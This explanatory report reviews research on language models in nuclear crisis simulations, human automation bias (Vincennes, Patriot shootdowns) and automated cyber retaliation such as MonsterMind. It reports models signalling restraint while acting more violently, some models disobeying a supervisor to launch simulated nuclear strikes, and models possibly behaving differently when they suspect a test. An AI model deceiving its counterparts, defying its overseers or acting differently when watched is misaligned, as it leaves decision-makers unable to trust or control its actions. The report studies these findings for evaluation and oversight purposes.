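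GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions, and GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, matched them on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were also more likely to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon. Payne later described the models in this experiment as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, which overstates the results.

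The simulated teams were also poor substitutes for real ones. Their members agreed in what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. An agency that simulated a committee this way would get much the same opinion from every member.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues had five models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list of options. Each model's recommendations differed in substance from one answer to the next. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, probably because it had fewer sensible replies.

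AI companies have since replaced all the models in these three experiments, but the first replacements were not obviously safer. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models. Some of them disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Models that reasoned longer were no more reliable.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's February 2026 tournament is the most detailed of these experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. Over the 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

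In every turn, each model went through the same steps:

1. It assessed the crisis, its own judgement and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move, called the signal, and chose a move, called the action. The two could differ.

Both sides chose their actions at the same time. The program then shifted territory towards the side with the more violent action, in proportion to how much more violent it was. A side that got five points ahead won outright. The models chose from descriptions of 30 actions, adapted from Kahn's ladder, and could not see the value assigned to each one. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000.

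Recording signals and actions separately made it possible to measure deception. When Claude's actions were mild, they matched its signals 84% of the time. At escalation values between 200 and 500, where nuclear threats and strikes begin, 70% of its actions were more violent than it had signaled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall.

At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going further than saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

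All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear attack or threat, but the program's rule for random accidents raised its move to the maximum.

Eight of the 30 options were forms of accommodation, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models picked none of them in about 650 choices. Losing models sometimes chose less violent actions, but the mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

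Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to yield. The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. A side that pulled back while its rival advanced lost more territory than if it had stood still, and gained nothing in return. According to one briefing, backing down would set off a "cascade of defections" among allies. The models could propose a ceasefire, but no rule rewarded a bargain like the one in 1962, when Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island.

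The result is still a useful warning that if an agency tells a model to protect its country's position and does not mention the value of a compromise, the model may never propose one.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whichever model held more territory at the deadline won. The deadlines changed which model did best. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

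| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back while its opponents advanced, and it lost every time. It used nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. The median score for its most violent action in each game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning). Claude's median stayed at about 850 with or without a deadline, so its losses in games with a deadline were mainly due to the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

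In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude concluded from this that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

The numbers are so small that a swing from 0 wins in 4 to 6 wins in 8 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories. One briefing said that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. However, GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a deadline scenario that was only a race for mineral rights.

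Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, found GPT-4o mini much less sensitive to time. He gave it 640 descriptions of possible invasions, ran each one 100 times, and asked for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). Strong public support at home raised the score by about 26 points, and good odds of victory raised it by about 23. A closing window of opportunity made little difference by itself.

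The two findings may be compatible. In Chupilkin's scenarios, a leader who waited would lose an opportunity, while in Payne's games, a side that was behind at the deadline would lose everything. GPT-5.2 may have been responding more to the certainty of defeat than to the deadline itself. Changing only the time limit would be a good test of this, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) makes a known end date a separate condition in its games.

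Deadlines matter for automation because agencies are trying to shorten the time between a warning and a decision. As the deadline approached in Payne's games, the models followed the same steps as before and did not have to think faster. Only the text they were given changed. A crisis system would routinely produce similar text, such as "the launchers will be ready in one hour". A model that recommended restraint in tests without a deadline might recommend something very different in response to such text, when the officer reading its advice would have the least time to question it.

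### Eight models and 151 scenarios

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked many more questions but kept each one short. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation, 25 on arms control, 25 on stopping another country's nuclear programme, and 25 on whether to build nuclear weapons.

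In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The model, acting as an adviser, must recommend one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. When the country was the United States and the enemy was China, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat in one answer, on the grounds that it would set a clear red line without starting a nuclear war.

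The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, shuffling the options every time, and collected 380,560 answers.

The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu AI's GLM) of their escalation answers. Almost all of these answers were threats. Strikes made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended one. There is no human comparison, so nobody knows whether experts given the same five options would threaten nuclear war more or less often.

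The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts:

| Model | Prompts with five identical answers | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
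| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The 43% figure is less bad than it sounds, because even a model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row on only 44% of prompts (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). But such a model would also give the same answer at least four times out of five on 84% of prompts, and the actual figure was 67%. On some prompts, the models' answers must therefore have been close to evenly split. The right-hand column is more worrying. On about a quarter of prompts, one officer might get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, while a colleague who asked the same question a minute later might not.

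A model that answers consistently can still recommend extreme actions. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear strikes most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

How often the models chose nuclear threats or strikes depended heavily on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, the average rate across the models was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be justified. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But an American analyst who asked a model to play North Korea would face an opponent that chose nuclear threats or strikes three times as often as the models did for the United States. If the model learned this mainly from what Americans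 write about North Korea, it would be presenting Americans' own beliefs to them as evidence, much as RYAN did for the Soviets.

Added sentences had a smaller effect. The researchers inserted a claim that the country's survival might be at stake and a remark that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike. The rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

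The fixed answer options distorted some results. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control in about 70% of their answers, which looks hawkish. The researchers repeated a few prompts with "None of the above" added as an option. On arms control, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Many of the refusals may therefore have come from having to choose between yes and no.

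Newer versions have also superseded most of these eight models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The successors of ERNIE and GLM may not rank in the same order.

### Models that rarely escalated

Six months before his tournament, Payne published an experiment in which models were very cautious. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), he gave five models three ways to handle a dispute with another country. Negotiating was certain to gain half a point, matching the other side's move had a 50% chance of gaining one point, and escalating had a 25% chance of gaining two. Each choice was worth half a point on average.

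In three scenarios written in English, the models escalated once in more than 700 decisions, but they took moderate risks, especially when losing. In a border dispute, they matched the other side's move 75% of the time when the text described a loss and 32% of the time when it described a possible gain. Payne concluded that earlier warnings about escalation were "overly simplistic".

His French version of the border dispute, in which the same models escalated 12 times in 245 decisions, weakens that conclusion a little. In the nuclear game in Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A test in one language may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would behave in an agency that works in another.

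Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to make a model less aggressive. They reran the peaceful version of the game that Rivera and colleagues had designed, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They then made simple changes that an official with no technical training could make:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
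|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness in the answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are therefore premature. Their experiment is too narrow to show that, because it tested one weak model in one scenario, with ten runs for each change. Even the least aggressive version escalated somewhat over the 14 days. The score also doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every threat could score well. And if a sentence or two can halve a model's aggression, a careless or hostile sentence could probably increase it.

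In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options that American universities had given groups of students in exercises on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability. They picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, when agreement was about what random choices would produce with three to six options. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the exercises went on, which suggests that the exercises themselves pushed players in that direction.

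### Why the results differ so much

Differences between models cannot explain the whole contrast, because some models escalated often in one study and rarely in another. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the models that escalated once in more than 700 decisions in 2025, but it used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games in 2026. GPT-5.2 used them in 64% of its games but recommended a strike in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues.

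| Experiment | Options | Length | What the set-up rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, 2025 | 3 | One decision | Nothing extra for escalating | One escalation in over 700 decisions |
| Jensen and colleagues | 2 to 5 | One decision | Nothing; the model gives advice | Strikes in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Solopova and colleagues | 3 to 6 per decision | Up to 2 rounds | No score | Choices more severe in round 2 |
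| Rivera and colleagues | 27 | 14 turns | Each country has its own aims | Sudden escalation, rare nuclear use |
| Payne, 2026 | 30 | Up to 40 turns | Territory for the more violent side | Nuclear use in 95% of games |

Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues count answers, while Payne counts games, each of which contains many decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn, for a total of about 32 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 48% of such games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48). Repeated play accounts for more of the gap. In a long game, each side's last move becomes part of the other's next prompt, so an opponent can answer a threat with a larger one, which can't happen with a single question.

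Goals matter at least as much. In Payne's 2025 experiment, escalation added risk without improving the average result, so a cautious player had no reason to choose it. In his 2026 game, the more violent side took territory, and a player who ignored that would lose. Models that respond to such incentives are doing roughly what the designer asked. Such a test shows what a model will do when given a particular goal, which is useful to an agency only if the agency gives its model a similar goal.

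A fixed menu of actions can skew results by leaving out the answer an adviser would naturally give, such as requesting another satellite image or phoning an ally, or by offering a nuclear strike to a model that would never have raised the idea. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked them directly whether to launch a strike. All nine models took part when he presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

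Models may be able to tell that the crises in these experiments are simulated. Human players also know that a wargame is not real, but they bring a fear of nuclear war that models may lack. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given a task that nobody would yet give it in reality. Commanding a nuclear arsenal is one such task. A model that suspects a game might launch weapons more freely than it would advise in a real crisis, or it might behave unusually well because it expects someone to grade it. The published results cannot show which is more common.

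### Testing a model that advises analysts

An agency that wants a model to help analysts in a crisis would learn little from a simulation in which the model plays a president. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that people will use, including its instructions, documents and software tools, because any of these can change the answers. The test cases should also resemble ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed far fewer signs of recognising a test when researchers simulated its normal use than when they wrote test questions by hand. An agency could build its cases from its analysts' old requests, with the names and dates changed.

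The model should answer in its own words, so that it can ask for more evidence or recommend waiting. Testers would change one thing at a time. They could present the same troop movements with no deadline, with a day to decide and with an hour, then repeat all three with the model advising a different country. Any large change in the advice would need a justification that an experienced analyst accepts.

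Testers need to run each version many times, because a dangerous answer may be rare. To be 95% sure that a model recommends a reckless step less than 1% of the time, they need about 300 runs in a row with no such recommendation. For 20 cases with three deadlines each, that comes to 18,000 answers, less than a twentieth of the number Jensen and colleagues collected.

Experienced analysts should judge the same cases without the model, as the experts did for Lamparth and colleagues. The scoring has to penalise excessive caution as well as aggression, because a model that always recommended waiting would pass any test that penalised only escalation. Such a model would have been useless to Israel in October 1973. The agency also needs to compare what analysts recommend with and without the model's advice, since bad advice does less harm if the analysts reject it.

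Finally, the agency would have to repeat these tests, like its accuracy tests, whenever it switched models.

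## Whether people catch the machine's errors

Rules that require human approval depend on people usually noticing when a machine gives them bad advice. In experiments, people reject most bad advice, but the tasks are much easier than the work on a night shift.

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Suppose the power company's software recommends cutting off the contractor who logged in at 3 a.m. An analyst makes an error of commission if she agrees even though a repair ticket on her desk explains the login. If the login is instead a real intruder's and the software ranks it as harmless, she makes an error of omission by never looking at it. Human approval does not protect against errors of omission, because the software gives her nothing to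 approve when it raises no alert.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-reliance, is the habit of rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, an analyst who spent a night investigating a false alarm may dismiss a real alarm the next night.

### Why people check accurate software less

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because people who check accurate software rarely find a mistake. If a proper check takes five minutes and the software is wrong one time in ten, an analyst finds one mistake for every 50 minutes of checking. If it is wrong one time in 100, she needs more than eight hours to find one, and few people will keep checking carefully when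 they find only one mistake a shift.

Better software can still leave fewer errors overall. The catch rates in this table are invented:

| Software | Wrong recommendations in 400 | Share the analyst catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 40 | 80% | 8 |
| 99% accurate | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| Normally 99% accurate, but 90% tonight | 40 | 25% | 30 |

An analyst who caught none of the 99% accurate software's errors would still let through only four, half as many as a careful colleague using the weaker software. The danger is that she will have lost the habit of checking by the time an intruder finds a way to fool the software.

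### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, responded to advice while identifying aircraft in pictures. Participants decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and either seven or ten seconds for each.

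In most rounds a "teammate" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers described the teammate as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single score. They estimated that people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

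The top of that curve is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. A switch to a correct answer is also a good use of the advice, so switching doesn't always mean error. Among people who did badly in practice, about half of the switches that changed accuracy were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% for those who knew most. This is a better sign that knowledge helps.

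People who were better at the task were also less likely to switch their answers after AI advice. Those who identified none of the five practice aircraft correctly switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who identified all of them. An agency that lets software do all the routine work may therefore be weakening the skill its staff need to question the software.

### The West Point comparison

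In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
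| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

When the advice was wrong, members of the public followed it nearly one time in five and cadets about one time in twelve. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in it. Cadets were also better at judging which advice deserved attention. They switched their answers nearly twice as often for a teammate described as well tested as for one still in testing, while members of the public switched almost equally often for both.

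Kahn and colleagues count the 45% and 44% as algorithm aversion, which would make it far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion. They say they looked only at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the table covers 1,592 rounds for the public, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which that group received any AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580). The figures therefore seem to include many people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was right.

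The difference in automation bias is better supported, but military training may not have caused it. The cadets were volunteers, West Point selects its students, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The seven- and ten-second limits put some pressure on participants, but neither group had anything at stake.

The set-up also made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in an agency, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an analyst usually sees the software's ranking first. The experiment could not measure errors of omission. However, cadets are students, and an experienced analyst may do better on material she knows well.

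### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that identification.

The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contradicts that account. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people had to do this.

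Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, but in the last half-minute or so before the captain fired, an operator reported that it was descending. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

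By then the crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, because he had not adjusted his equipment to follow the airliner. Navy medical experts suggested that the man who reported the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit his expectations, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

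General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it settled the issue. The military was investigating itself, and it cleared the crew of culpable conduct, but the altitude evidence is still credible because it comes from the ship's own recordings and counts against the crew.

The Vincennes is therefore a strong example of people misreporting a machine's correct data, but a weak example of people overruling a machine's verdict. Unlike Stanislav Petrov, whose judgement corrected a computer's error in 1983, the crew introduced an error that the computer had not made.

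### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the Iraq war, crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, fired on friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot later misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a third airman died.

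The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile system's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriot crews faced only nine enemy missiles while the coalition flew 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny rate of misclassification could be deadly. American crews fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft.

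*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, attributes the shootdowns partly to automation bias but warns against blaming the crews too much. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the crews' training did not account for this. The Army inquiry, which Hawley quotes, criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training that relied on rote drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

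The software failed, but Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the Tornado's own identification equipment had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which described the state of its communications and does not mean that it fired by itself.

Trust in the software also had benefits. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. A crew that stopped to question every warning might have let a missile through. The Defense Science Board still wanted operators to have more control.

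A general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have helped either the Vincennes crew or the Patriot crews and endangered the other. The adviser on the Vincennes needed to look at his display, while the Patriot crews needed information from another source, such as a reliable link to other radars.

### Seventy-two seconds per alert

An analyst who has to approve 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. That may be enough for a suspicious email, since the analysts in Bono's trial judged one in less than a minute. Investigating a possible intrusion takes longer. At the speeds Banstola and colleagues reported for one university analyst, she could review about 63 alerts in a shift with an AI agent or 32 without one.

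If an analyst's employer expects 400 approvals but she can properly consider fewer than one in six, she will have to click through the rest. The log would still show 400 human decisions, and the company could say that it had kept a human in the loop. The design of the screen would then matter a great deal, because a tired analyst will usually approve if approval takes one click and refusal needs a written explanation.

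She could give the most important decisions far more attention without working longer. If she spends 30 seconds on each of 380 low-risk alerts, she uses 3 hours and 10 minutes and has 14.5 minutes left for each of the other 20. The company should choose those 20 by how much harm a mistake would do, not by the software's confidence, because otherwise she would spend only 30 seconds checking an alert that the software had misjudged with high confidence.

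For the low-risk alerts, letting the software act openly and auditing a sample would be more honest than recording approvals that nobody had time to consider. The company would also learn more from carefully auditing 20 of these actions than from 380 hurried approvals.

### How uncertainty disappears on the way up

Even if an analyst notices that a result is doubtful, her doubts may not reach the minister who acts on it. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The country's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the work. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and ran an exercise about election security in which 16 senior officials responded to invented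 AI findings.

Hughes and colleagues describe how several measures of uncertainty become one:

1. The analyst starts with technical details, such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data.
2. She reduces these to the model's accuracy and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. She combines accuracy and consistency into one rating of statistical confidence.
4. That rating helps to determine the wording of the final assessment, such as "likely".

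They recommend this simplification because a busy minister cannot use a page of error rates. But it can hide why the assessment is uncertain. Suppose software links the intruder at the power company to a foreign military unit, and the minister reads that confidence is moderate. The rating may be moderate because a dependable model had very little evidence, and then she should wait for more. It may also be moderate because an unreliable model found what looks like a perfect match, and then she should ask for an assessment by another method.

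Summaries can also make a conclusion sound more certain than it is. If a conclusion depends on four independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, it has only a 66% chance of being right (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). An official who repeats only the last step's confidence level would call the conclusion "highly likely" when, on the scale British analysts use, it is only "likely".

The officials in the exercise scrutinised AI findings much more than they usually scrutinise other intelligence, and wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret. They had more confidence in AI's ability to detect events than to explain their causes. One official admitted to knowing too little about AI to feel confident making a decision, which is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

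This is only partly reassuring. The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful, and they knew that the findings came from AI. Those interviewed generally agreed that most final reports need little more than a statement that AI was used. Hughes and colleagues advise that minor uses need no label, but without one, officials may not know that there is an AI source to be sceptical of.

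Hughes and colleagues suggest keeping the main report simple and providing technical details on request. They also suggest giving officials a short briefing from an expert just before a major decision. The briefing is the more promising idea, because an official who knows little about AI may not know which details to request.

### What helps people catch errors

Training is the most common proposal, and the two survey experiments give it some support. General lessons about AI are probably less useful than lessons about the particular system. The Patriot crews needed to know that their software could mistake a jet for a missile and what that mistake looked like on the screen, and they needed practice in rejecting it. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises" after the shootdowns. Fogarty had similarly suggested in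 1988 that live missile exercises include drones that flew like airliners. Neither recommendation included a measurement of how much the practice would help.

Independent checking has better evidence behind it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently. Elaborate explanations can increase misplaced trust. A simple way to apply this is to have a second analyst judge the evidence without seeing the machine's answer or the first analyst's.

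If two analysts each accepted 18% of wrong recommendations, as the public did in the experiment, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept about 3% of them (0.18 × 0.18). If the second analyst sees that the first has approved, the figure could be close to 18%. Three other people on the Vincennes supported the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have come to believe it independently.

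Second assessments take a lot of staff time, and an agency could hardly double-check 400 alerts a shift. It could double-check every public attribution and every action on a foreign network, because these are rare and hard to reverse.

A cheaper way to measure how often analysts miss the software's errors is to plant some deliberately. Airport X-ray machines do something similar when they occasionally add the image of a weapon to the picture of a harmless bag. A security centre could insert four wrong recommendations into each shift of 400 alerts and block the action if the analyst approved one. An analyst who approved 15 of the 80 errors planted over 20 shifts would have a miss rate of about 19%, give or take nine percentage points. Planted errors would also remind analysts that the software makes mistakes, which matters most when its real mistakes are rare.

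Analysts may learn to recognise the planted errors, which are often cruder than real ones, and they may come to resent the tests if managers use the results to punish them. Planted recommendations also cannot reveal errors of omission. To measure those, the centre would have to hide test intrusions among the low-ranked events. The FBI could do the same with tips.

Better displays can make checking easier. The large screens the Vincennes's captain was watching could not show altitude, so Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding it. With that change, the captain would have had the one fact that contradicted the crew's belief in front of him when he decided to fire.

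### Testing serving analysts

Kahn and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how militaries use AI advice, and they call for similar experiments with sergeants and more experienced officers. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands need a different test, in which serving analysts work a full shift on their usual kind of material.

Researchers could randomly vary whether analysts have 72 seconds or ten minutes for each case, whether the software is wrong 1% or 10% of the time, and whether analysts record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer. They would count the good advice that analysts reject as well as the bad advice they accept, and include threats that the software misses. A comparison group without the software would show whether analysts do better with it.

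A study comparing how often two groups catch the machine's errors would be large but practical. To distinguish a group that catches 80% of wrong recommendations from one that catches 70%, researchers need about 300 wrong recommendations in each group. With four per shift, each group would need 75 shifts, or somewhat more if the same people work many of them. An agency that already plants errors in its queues would have much of the data.

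## Whether automated cyber responses lead to escalation

The risk of escalation from an automated response depends mainly on how far the response reaches. Disconnecting an office laptop by mistake is easy to undo, but a mistaken attack on a server in another country could start a dispute between two governments.

### Five responses, from nearest to farthest

The power company could isolate the server the intruder logged in to, or block all traffic from the address he used. The police could take over the rented server he came from if a criminal group runs it, or the military could disable it if it is abroad. The government could also retaliate by harming something else that belongs to whoever sent him.

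| Response | Known to be automated? | Who approves it in the United States | Who approves it in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one's own machine | Yes | The network's owner | The network's owner |
| Blocking traffic | Yes, for decades | The network's owner or internet provider | The network's owner or internet provider |
| Taking over a criminal server | Partly | Usually a judge | An independent commission |
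| Disabling a server abroad | Not publicly | The president, or an official acting for him | The commission, after officials consult the foreign minister |
| Retaliating | Not publicly | The president, or an official acting for him | Outside the 2025 law, which covers only preventing harm |

NSPM-13, a presidential directive from 2018, governs American military operations on foreign networks. It let the president delegate some decisions to the defense secretary. Its text is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it allows a standing approval, under which software could act without new permission each time.

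Japan's 2025 law on "active cyber defence" allows police and the armed forces to enter and disable a server used in a serious attack, normally with prior approval from a commission. In an emergency, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards. This saves time but still keeps people involved in the decision, because an official has to judge that there is an emergency.

A single approval can cover a very large number of automatic actions. In August 2023, the FBI and its foreign partners took control of Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. After a judge approved the method, the FBI redirected the network's traffic to its own servers, which automatically made the infected machines download a program that removed the malware.

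In its cyber strategy, the FBI plans to adopt AI agents that "securely scale defense and disruption", and disruption includes taking down an adversary's infrastructure. The FBI promises that the work will remain "under human review and legal controls", but does not specify whether a person will review each action before it happens. Its tools for remote operations must be "court-authorized or otherwise lawfully authorized", so a judge will not necessarily see every case.

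### MonsterMind

The only publicly described plan to automate retaliation is MonsterMind, an NSA programme. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked many of the agency's documents in 2013, described it to the journalist James Bamford in an interview published by Wired in August 2014. The software would constantly look for traffic patterns that indicated an attack, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014). It would then block the attack, as older programs already did. Unlike them, it would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", according to a passage reproduced in Statewatch's *James Bamford interviews Edward Snowden*.

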